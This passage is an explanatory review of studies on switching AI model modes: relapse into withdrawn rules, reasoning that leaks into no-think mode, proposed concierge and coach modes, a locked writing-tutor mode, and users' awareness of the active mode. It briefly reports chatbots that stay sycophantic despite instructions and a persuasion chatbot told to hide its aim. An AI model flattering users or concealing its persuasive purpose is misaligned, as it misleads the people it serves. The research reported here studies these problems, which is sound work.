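In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) tried to teach the model itself which rules had ended. They first measured the problem in Llama-3.1-8B, using 240 conversations of up to eight turns. A scripted user added, changed and withdrew formatting rules, such as writing in capital letters or staying under 80 words, and sometimes digressed.

The share of active rules the model followed fell steadily from 88.7 percent on the first turn to 65.3 percent on the eighth. The model also followed withdrawn rules on 11 percent of the turns after a change. As in Zhu's test, this rate showed no upward trend, but the model did not get better at dropping old rules either.

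These figures leave out rules that a model often follows by accident. About 94 percent of ordinary answers avoided a forbidden word such as "very" without being told to, so avoiding it after the user lifts the ban is not evidence of relapse. Yang (2026) had the same difficulty in *When Instructions Change* with prohibitions, which made up 38 percent of the lapsed rules in simulated conversations. The tenant faces it too, since a cautious answer after the rule about verified facts ends could be a relapse or just good judgment.

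Having the model list the current rules before each answer made the problem worse when Varshney and Yadav tried it without any training. The list was right only 0.3 percent of the time. The model also followed fewer active rules and more often went back to following rules that had been switched off.

They then trained the model in two stages. It first learned from examples of correct lists and of answers that followed them. It then generated its own lists and answers, and software kept an answer for further training only if the list was exactly right and the answer followed every active rule and no withdrawn ones.

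The model learned to write the list, but it relapsed more than twice as often as before. A third stage, preference training, corrected this. The researchers trained the model to favor the better of two answers to the same conversation, using 931 such pairs. In most pairs, the worse answer followed a withdrawn rule.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct list of rules | Active rules followed | Relapse | Relapse on a test with unfamiliar rules |
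|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 80% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| After two stages | 92% | 94% | 25.8% | 24.6% |
| After preference training | 89% | 90% | 4.2% | 9.4% |

The first three columns come from a test with the kinds of rules the model had practiced. When the test included unfamiliar kinds, the trained model's list was right only about half the time, so a wrong list may have caused some of those relapses.

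The first two stages probably failed because they only showed the model good answers. Discarding a relapse removes a bad example, but it doesn't teach the model that relapse is bad. The training also made the model more likely to follow rules in general, including withdrawn ones. Even training on single messages, where no rule ended, raised the relapse rate on the unfamiliar test from 13.0 to 16.4 percent.

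Two further experiments support this explanation. Training on preference pairs in which the worse answer broke an active rule raised the relapse rate to 28.4 percent on the unfamiliar test. Swapping the labels on half of the original pairs left the rate almost the same as in the second stage. The model improved only when training marked relapse itself as the mistake.

Zhu and Yuan had found a similar gap between stating rules and following them when the rules were still in force. An assistant that correctly says the verified-facts rule is off has therefore given only weak evidence that it has stopped following the rule.

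The full training also lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions given in a single message, from 72.5 to 66.0 percent. Averaging the trained model's weights with the original's recovered most of that loss but brought relapse back to about its original level. In a second training run with Llama, relapse was again lower than before training, but the difference could have been due to chance. The method clearly reduced relapse in Qwen2.5-7B, from 23.0 to 14.4 percent.

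Yang trained larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to write down each rule's status before answering, and penalized answers that followed lapsed rules. Before training, the share of turns on which Qwen3-32B followed all its active rules fell by 32.5 percentage points over 30 turns. After training, it fell by 3 points. Yang does not separately report how often the models followed lapsed rules, so it's unclear how much the training reduced this.

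### Does it help to name the withdrawn rule?

A simpler approach is to remind the model that a rule has ended, but Zhu's results were the opposite of Varshney and Yadav's. Both studies tested models with 8 billion parameters and no extra training.

| Relapse rate | Zhu | Varshney and Yadav |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 13.5% | 13.0% |
| Reminder naming what the user withdrew | 8.7% | 38.0% |
| List of only the rules in force | 0% | 14.8% |

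The difference in the last row probably arises because Zhu's list replaced the conversation. Varshney and Yadav added their list to the conversation, so their model could still read the user's original request for capital letters, even though the list omitted it.

That can't explain the middle row, because both reminders added text to the conversation. In one sentence, Zhu named one function and said that the user had revoked the request. Varshney and Yadav attached a "do not follow" list of all the withdrawn rules to every user message, so their model repeatedly received the old rules in a form much like a list of rules to obey. They argue that any prominent mention of an old rule can lead a model of this size to follow it, but Zhu's result suggests that the wording and the number of mentions also matter.

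The models and tasks also differed, and a function name may work differently from a formatting rule. Zhu's result is less certain because one of the statistical checks on the reminder's benefit was borderline. However, an unrelated note of similar length did not reduce relapse, which suggests that the reminder's content mattered. Testing both reminders on the same model, first given once and then with every message, would show which difference matters.

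Zhu's most effective note also gave the model a new rule to follow instead. It said that the function was no longer needed and that the program should define no functions beyond those still required. Relapse fell to 4.7 percent, perhaps because the new rule excluded the old behavior. Likewise, the tenant might do better to write "Include arguments you haven't verified, and mark them as unverified" than "Stop following the rule about verified facts."

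### Do stronger models relapse?

Zhu's two stronger models dropped a request for an empty function every time, but harder tasks give an old requirement more ways to affect the answer. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested recent commercial models on 414 tasks in mathematics, programming, database queries and software tool use. A simulated user revealed each task over several messages, and each conversation had three versions. In the first, the user proposed a change, such as buying two bags instead of four, and then rejected it. In the second, the user accepted the change. The third contained only questions clarifying the original requirement.

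Combining the four kinds of task gives the following success rates. Qwen3-8B, the model that relapsed in Zhu's test, is included for comparison.

| Model | No interruption | Clarification only | Change rejected | Change accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.0% | 60.9% | 53.9% | 59.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.1% | 54.1% | 58.2% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 55.8% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 50.2% |
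| Qwen3-8B | 48.8% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 44.0% |

Clarification alone lowered every model's score, so a drop after a proposed change isn't necessarily due to the old or rejected requirement. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 7 points lower after a rejected change than after clarification alone, and Qwen3-8B scored more than 15 points lower. DeepSeek V4-Flash scored 5 points lower after an accepted change than after clarification alone. Claude Sonnet 5 scored higher after either kind of change.

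Accepted changes test relapse more closely than rejected proposals do, because the original requirement was in force until the user replaced it, whereas a rejected proposal never took effect. Chen and colleagues examined tasks that models had solved without interruption but failed after a change was accepted or rejected. Across ten models, the old requirement appeared in 31 percent of the errors that followed an accepted change, so most of those errors showed no trace of it. The rejected proposal appeared in 60 percent of the errors that followed a rejection.

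Across four of the models, success fell by an average of 21 points after four rejected proposals, compared with 8 points after four rounds of clarification. A user who thinks aloud and discards several ideas may therefore get a worse answer than one who states only the final choice.

Coding agents showed no such average decline in *SpecPath*, a test by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026). *SpecPath* gave 14 combinations of models and agent software five tasks based on real changes to public code. Each task had several conversation histories that ended with the same requirements. The user might state them directly, repeat them, reveal them in parts, replace an earlier request, or cancel one. The agents succeeded 78.8 percent of the time with the direct version and 78.7 percent on average with the others.

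Some individual results did look like relapse. In one task, the user first asked that a program keep its old behavior when a required password or other secret was missing, then asked for an error message instead. The agent's program kept the old behavior. In 35 of the 100 sets where an agent succeeded with the direct version, it failed with at least one of the four other histories. But agents sometimes fail even when the request stays the same, so four more attempts would produce some failures anyway. The count also includes histories in which the user canceled nothing.

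*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5's score on school mathematics fell from 99.0 to 80.5 percent when the user's request changed six times. Only two of the six changes revised an earlier detail. The other four added information or switched tasks, so the drop can't measure relapse alone.

These results suggest that stronger models usually stop following a simple request when told to, though an old requirement can still interfere with harder tasks. None of the tests involved turning off a style or personality in a commercial product. Failures in products also don't always come from the model. In one of the Cursor cases, the software was still sending the old mode's instructions.

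### Reasoning that continues with thinking off

A trained switch can fail to turn off a behavior even when the conversation contains no earlier instruction to keep it going. Qwen3's no-think signal should make the model answer without reasoning at length first. If it reasons anyway, the cause may be its training, which taught both modes to the same network. Researchers call this leakage. Unlike relapse, it can occur in the first message of a new chat.

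*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* used another model to check for reasoning in answers that three Qwen3 models, with 4 billion to 14 billion parameters, gave to mathematics and science questions with thinking turned off. It detected reasoning in 92 to 100 percent of them. Turning thinking off did remove most visible signs of second thoughts, such as the words "wait" and "hmm". On one mathematics test, the number of such words across all of Qwen3-8B's answers fell from 83,703 to 646.

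The judge's figure also includes reasoning that a user might want. Showing the steps is a normal way to answer a mathematics question, and the study's printed example asks the model to "reason step by step". Lei and colleagues provide better evidence of models not following instructions, since their models often failed to give just the answer when told to. Their results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash also show that reasoning with thinking off isn't confined to small models.

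*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* investigated the source of leakage by comparing versions of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on different examples. A version trained only on direct answers averaged 430 tokens on the mathematics test. One trained on both direct answers and long reasoning averaged 2,971 tokens with thinking off, so training on long reasoning had changed how the model behaved even in that mode. Some of the leaked reasoning was probably useful, since this version solved 77 percent of the problems, compared with 53 percent for the first.

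### Retraining, rebuilding or splitting the model

The same study reduced leakage by using more training examples and teaching long reasoning before mixing in direct answers. On the mathematics test, no-think answers shrank from 1,086 to 586 tokens, and occurrences of words such as "wait" fell from 5,917 to 522. Accuracy stayed at about 63 percent.

The result was much less favorable on MMLU-STEM, which consists of multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. Answers became about half as long, but accuracy fell from 81 to 61 percent. A user who turns thinking off to save time might prefer the leaky version, while one who needs very short answers might not. Neither could tell from the name "no-think" what they would be giving up.

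Each layer of a language model contains attention and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave every layer two feed-forward parts, one for each mode. Software reads the latest think or no-think signal and uses the matching part throughout the answer. The two modes share the rest of the network, and the resulting model has about 1.67 times as many parameters as the original.

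They compared this design with a conventional network trained on the same examples. Both models started from a version of Qwen3-4B, and the table shows their answers with thinking off.

| Test | Network | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Words such as "wait" per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | Conventional | 35.3% | 8,665 | 6.01 |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | Two-part | 44.7% | 4,101 | 0.35 |
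| GPQA-Diamond, advanced science | Conventional | 46.0% | 2,514 | 5.34 |
| GPQA-Diamond, advanced science | Two-part | 45.9% | 736 | 0.23 |

The two-part network gave much shorter answers without losing accuracy on either test. Its higher accuracy on AIME is less certain, because that test has only 30 problems and the difference is about three of them. With thinking on, the two networks did about equally well on AIME.

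This design enforces the choice of feed-forward part, but it doesn't guarantee shorter answers, which are only the expected result of training that part on direct answers. Some reasoning remained, especially when the researchers started from a model that already reasoned at length. They suspect that the shared attention parts retain some of that behavior.

A developer can instead remove the switch. Qwen first combined thinking and non-thinking modes in one model, but later released Qwen3-4B-Instruct as a separate non-thinking model, whose users can't leave thinking on by mistake.

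Users who choose a non-thinking model can still get long reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 9,932 tokens per answer on AIME, compared with 12,506 for the original two-mode Qwen3-4B with thinking off. It solved 63 percent of the problems, while the two-mode model solved 23 percent. On the GPQA science questions, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's answers averaged only 445 tokens. Choosing the non-thinking model determines which network answers, but a user who needs a short answer to a hard problem still has to ask for one or set a length limit.

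## Assistants designed around explicit modes: a writing tutor and one mode per conversation

Switching modes can fail in many ways, so a company might offer no modes or choose them automatically, as ChatGPT's router did for people who never opened the menu. The best reason to let users choose is that the right behavior sometimes depends on something only they know.

Suppose the tenant writes, "Help me object to the rent increase." The assistant could write the letter, talk through the options, or ask whether the tenant has checked the deadline. Each reply would suit some tenants who send that message, so a router that has only the message can't determine which one this tenant wants.

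### Concierge, collaborator or coach

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose turning three roles into modes. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with the user, and a coach challenges the user when it matters. They also want companies to offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being.

One argument is that assistants now act as concierges because of how companies train them. People compare two replies and mark the one they prefer, and training makes replies like it more common. This rewards replies that please the user in the moment. Someone who keeps asking about another person's mixed romantic signals may hear each time that the person is "probably just busy". That answer may be reasonable once, but repeating it for several weeks can delay an honest look at the situation.

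Explicit modes also let people decide in advance how the assistant should treat them. A tenant who selects coach mode on Monday, while calm, is asking to be told if their case is weak, even if they are anxious by Friday. An assistant that chose its behavior based on Friday's anxious message might offer comfort instead.

This works only if the tenant knows what a coach does. Anderson and colleagues call for plain-language descriptions of what each mode changes, including when the model will challenge the user and how it handles uncertainty and risky requests. Unlike the name "Strict accuracy", a description such as "Coach questions your assumptions before helping you act" also gives the tenant something to check. If the coach writes the letter without asking anything, the mode isn't working.

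Anderson and colleagues also want companies to disclose what they optimized each mode for and to repeat their tests after major updates. Regular published tests would have helped users of Bing Chat's Precise style, which Microsoft changed substantially without changing its name.

A coach may impose the company's values on the user. To limit this risk, Anderson and colleagues say that the mode should be optional, that the assistant should briefly justify its challenges by the user's own goals or the evidence, and that users should be able to overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. The freedom to leave the mode also weakens the advance decision, since a tenant who dislikes Friday's answer can switch to concierge mode and get the letter anyway.

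Another objection is that companies could get the same result by adding instructions to an ordinary model. Anderson and colleagues expect those instructions to keep conflicting with the model's training. Shi and colleagues' experiments partly support this, because their models stayed sycophantic even when prompted to put correctness ahead of warmth.

*Position* does not test the three roles, but a small study of high school students, *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (2026), compared similar ones called Tutor, Collaborator and Solver. Students processed the material most actively with Tutor and least actively with Solver. They also showed more signs of stress with Tutor than with either of the other modes.

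People can also avoid a demanding mode by using another product. *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026) studied programming assistants, including one that guided students with questions and had the full context of their problem. Of the 30 students who used that version, one called it "super rigid" and 7 (23 percent) reported using another chatbot. In the other three groups, 9 to 15 percent did, but the difference could be due to chance.

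### A writing tutor with a locked mode

*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of an assistant with explicit modes. Its writing assistant had two modes, both running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Teach-me mode, the assistant helped people develop their own ideas but was not supposed to supply arguments or text for the essay. In Tell-me mode, it could supply either.

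Teach-me used a prompt that triggers Gemini's Guided Learning. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes Guided Learning and ChatGPT's similar Study Mode as features that make chatbots act more like tutors by explaining things gradually and checking the learner's understanding.

The researchers paid people in five countries to take part and analyzed the results of the 398 who passed two attention checks. Almost all had a university degree. They wrote at least 200 words on the four-day workweek, using summaries of four sources, under one of four conditions:

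- **Human-Only** (99 people): no assistant.
- **Standard Chatbot** (98): Tell-me from the start.
- **Engage-to-Unlock** (107): Teach-me at first, with Tell-me available once the draft contained a position and a supporting claim.
- **Time-Matched Unlock** (94): Teach-me at first, with Tell-me scheduled to become available after the same writing time as for someone in Engage-to-Unlock, whatever the draft contained.

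In the Engage-to-Unlock condition, a language model checked the draft for the two elements. Each counted for 50 percent if complete and 25 percent if partial, and a circle on the screen showed the total. At 100 percent, a banner announced that Tell-me had become available, but the assistant stayed in Teach-me until the writer switched modes.

Without an assistant, everyone then judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources. Half of the passages misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support.

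| Average per person | Human-Only | Standard Chatbot | Engage-to-Unlock | Time-Matched Unlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages to the assistant | – | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of the essay matching the assistant's wording | – | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Essay length in words | 277 | 308 | 299 | 286 |
| Minutes spent writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |

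People in the Engage-to-Unlock group wrote more of the essay in their own words than those in the Standard Chatbot group and spent about five more minutes on it. They also reported more effort, 5.2 versus 4.5 on a seven-point scale. They were no more frustrated, and the groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the essay, how much control they felt, or how comfortable they would be publishing it under their own name. However, the Engage-to-Unlock essays contained fewer counterclaims.

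They recovered the five minutes by judging the passages faster, and they were about as accurate as the other groups. When they spotted a flaw, they named its type correctly 90 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent in the Standard Chatbot group. Across all flawed passages, though, they spotted the flaw and named it correctly in 44 percent, compared with 38 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

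A person saved time only if they had a second task about the same sources. Someone who needed only the essay would have spent the extra five minutes without saving time later.

### Was it the modes or the lock?

Compared with the Standard Chatbot, Engage-to-Unlock added a teaching mode and also locked the generating mode, so these results don't show that giving people a choice of modes helps. A group with both modes available from the start would have separated the effects of the two changes.

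The results also do not clearly show that unlocking by effort is better than making people wait. Su and colleagues recruited the Time-Matched group separately instead of assigning people to it at random. In that group, 34 of the 94 people submitted without receiving the unlock, 14 of them because of a faulty timer.

Writers made little use of the locked mode, Tell-me. In the Engage-to-Unlock group, 98 people gained access to it, but only 46 sent it a message, and 81 percent of the group's messages went to Teach-me. Writers may have valued Teach-me's guidance, or they may have stayed with the mode that was already on, as many Bing Chat users probably did with Balanced.

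The 52 people who never used Tell-me may have wanted to write for themselves, missed the banner, or misunderstood what the mode offered. The study can't separate these explanations because it did not measure whether participants knew which mode was active. Participants' reasons are also hard to infer from behavior alone. In one published log, a participant selected Tell-me 18 minutes after it became available, sent no message, and submitted the essay less than two minutes later. The survey after the writing task asked about control, effort and disruption, and could easily have included a question about the mode.

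### Changing modes without disowning earlier replies

The two modes shared a conversation history, so if a writer got a paragraph in Tell-me mode and then switched back to Teach-me, the model's input would include a reply that its current instructions prohibited. The model might apologize for the paragraph, deny having written it, or follow its example and write another.

The system prompt told the model that earlier replies might come from another mode and had been appropriate at the time, so it should not apologize for them or express confusion. It should also never suggest that a different assistant had written them. If the subject came up, the model could say, "That draft was provided while Generation mode was active", and then offer to help the writer evaluate or develop the draft.

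This is a sensible way to prevent mode confusion. A writer who has just received a paragraph may well think the assistant can still write one, and the explanation corrects that belief when it matters. But the prompt did not identify which mode produced each reply, so unless the software labeled the replies separately, the model had to infer the mode from their content.

It's also unclear how well the instruction worked. Only 12 people, seven in Engage-to-Unlock and five in Time-Matched Unlock, returned to Teach-me after sending a message to Tell-me. Su and colleagues don't report what the assistant did with the earlier text in those conversations.

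The system enforced the lock on Tell-me but relied on the assistant to follow its prompt's limits in Teach-me. In the published log, the assistant correctly declined to say which strategy in the sources was best. A few messages later, it pointed the participant to one sentence in a source and asked what method it mentioned, which comes close to the leading questions its prompt prohibited. The assistant also said it was in "Guidance mode", the researchers' other name for Teach-me, although the button for the other mode said Tell-me. A participant could reasonably have wondered whether there was a third mode.

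### Starting a new conversation for each mode

In *When the Loop Closes*, Cheng and Song (2026) argue for stricter separation. They describe two prompt systems that Cheng built on a commercial assistant for personal use. System A had an analytical mode, an emotional mode and a "meta" mode for examining the system itself. The emotional mode used a separate file describing Cheng's values, attachments and self-image, and detailed instructions told the model not to use it in the other two modes.

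All of this text was in the same conversation. According to Cheng and Song, the meta mode therefore drifted from analyzing the system's design to analyzing Cheng. They explain this by the way a model calculates attention weights. If the earlier token *i* receives a score *s*ᵢ, its weight is

exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ),

where the sum covers all the tokens the model can attend to. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so no token in the conversation has a weight of exactly zero. An instruction to ignore the personal file can lower its weight but can't remove it, whereas text that isn't in the conversation has no weight at all.

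The calculation shows that an instruction can't guarantee separation, not that separation will noticeably fail. A very small weight may have no visible effect on an answer, and Cheng and Song acknowledge that models follow such instructions much more reliably than chance. They did not measure how often the personal file affected System A's answers.

The rest of their evidence is a case study of one person, Cheng, who was also the designer and first author. Within 48 hours of finishing System A, Cheng had begun handing decisions to it. During a screen-sharing call, Cheng typed a friend's remarks into the assistant instead of answering them. Cheng also asked another friend for non-AI criticism, then replied with text from System A without saying so. Both friends noticed something odd before they knew the cause, and one later became a co-author.

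Dated messages support this account, but they can't show that the failed separation caused the behavior. Cheng had finished the system in an overnight session and had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, though with no recorded episode in the previous five years. The paper states that an episode could explain some of what happened.

System B allowed one mode per conversation. To change modes, Cheng had to delete the conversation and start another, so the personal file was never present in the analytical or meta mode. The same problems did not return, but Cheng now knew the danger and had removed material from the control file that could prompt speculation about the user's psychology. System B's trial was also short, because the messages in the study end less than two weeks after System A's failure.

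Zhu's coding experiment, in which replacing the conversation stopped Qwen3-8B from following canceled requests, is better evidence for starting afresh.

### What the restriction costs

Cheng and Song note that System B could not use emotional context in its analysis, even when that would have helped. The tenant would have a more ordinary problem when switching to "Strict accuracy" after an hour of brainstorming. The chat would contain the lease terms, the landlord's letter and a dozen doubtful arguments. The tenant would have to enter the lease terms and letter again, or paste in the whole chat and bring the doubtful arguments back.

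A product could reduce this drawback by storing documents outside the conversation. The assistant in Su and colleagues' study could read the essay draft and the sources directly, so a new chat could have started with both but none of the earlier replies. Memory features would also need limits, because a profile built from the brainstorming chat could carry its assumptions into the strict chat.

One mode per conversation solves only part of the problem. The assistant can still gradually stop following a rule during a long chat, and a tenant with two chats open can type into the wrong one. The mode also stays on when the user forgets about it, unlike a mode that lasts only while the user holds down a pedal.

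Cheng concluded that the user's intentions mattered more than the design, and eventually stopped using System B. Someone determined to mix the modes can always copy text between chats. The restriction is more useful to people like the tenant, who would mix them by accident.

### What users know about the active mode

Apparently no one has published an experiment in which people using an AI assistant are interrupted and asked which mode is on. The closest measurement is in *Exploring Learner Autonomy Through Chatbot Mode Selection*, a conference abstract from April 2026. Students in a large online course had a chatbot with a general mode and a mode that drew on reference material. Of 121 students surveyed after the course, more than 40 percent did not know they could choose a mode.

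Those students could not have known which mode was active, so the result suggests mode confusion may be common even with two simple options. The survey doesn't show how many of the remaining students could have named the active mode at a given moment. Students who knew about the choice preferred the general mode for convenience and the reference mode for precision.

Users who miss the menu are unlikely to work out the mode from the answers. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people solved problems with two chatbots, one much more sycophantic than the other. Half noticed no difference, and users often attributed differences to the task or to how they had worded their questions. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people used either a standard chatbot or a personalized one. Both groups rated their chatbot's tendency to agree with them about equally, although participants had no second chatbot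 for comparison.

A prominent switch may help. In *From Perception to Action*, Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026) gave 11 people a chatbot with Energy-efficient, Balanced and Performance modes for five days. It displayed an estimate of the energy each reply used. Participants sent 56 percent of their messages in Energy-efficient mode, and 10 of the 11 said they had actively chosen it when they didn't need high accuracy. But the researchers recruited their own contacts and reminded them every morning to use the chatbot, so ordinary users might give the switch less attention.

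Software can also point out a likely mistake without changing the mode. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) describes an assistant with general, homework and practice modes. If a student asks a homework question in another mode, the assistant prompts the student to select the right one. This is partly meant to stop students from getting direct answers, but an assistant could ask the tenant in the same way, "Do you want me to check this or just brainstorm?"

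The best experiment on what an indicator should contain is in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), though it did not involve switchable modes. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to the same chatbot, which argued for a government policy, while the notice on the screen varied.

| Notice on the screen | Average shift toward the policy, on a 100-point scale |
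|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label alone failed to reduce persuasion, although almost 98 percent of the people who saw only the label remembered it. It gave them little new information, since nearly everyone in the study knew they were talking to an AI. The longer notice disclosed the chatbot's aim and its instructions to hide that aim. This supports Anderson and colleagues' call for descriptions over bare names, although a notice about a friendly tone would be much less alarming and might have a smaller effect.

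Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked people only after the conversation whether they had seen an AI label. Of those who saw no notice, 29.5 percent said they had. This is a reason to test mode awareness during use rather than afterwards.
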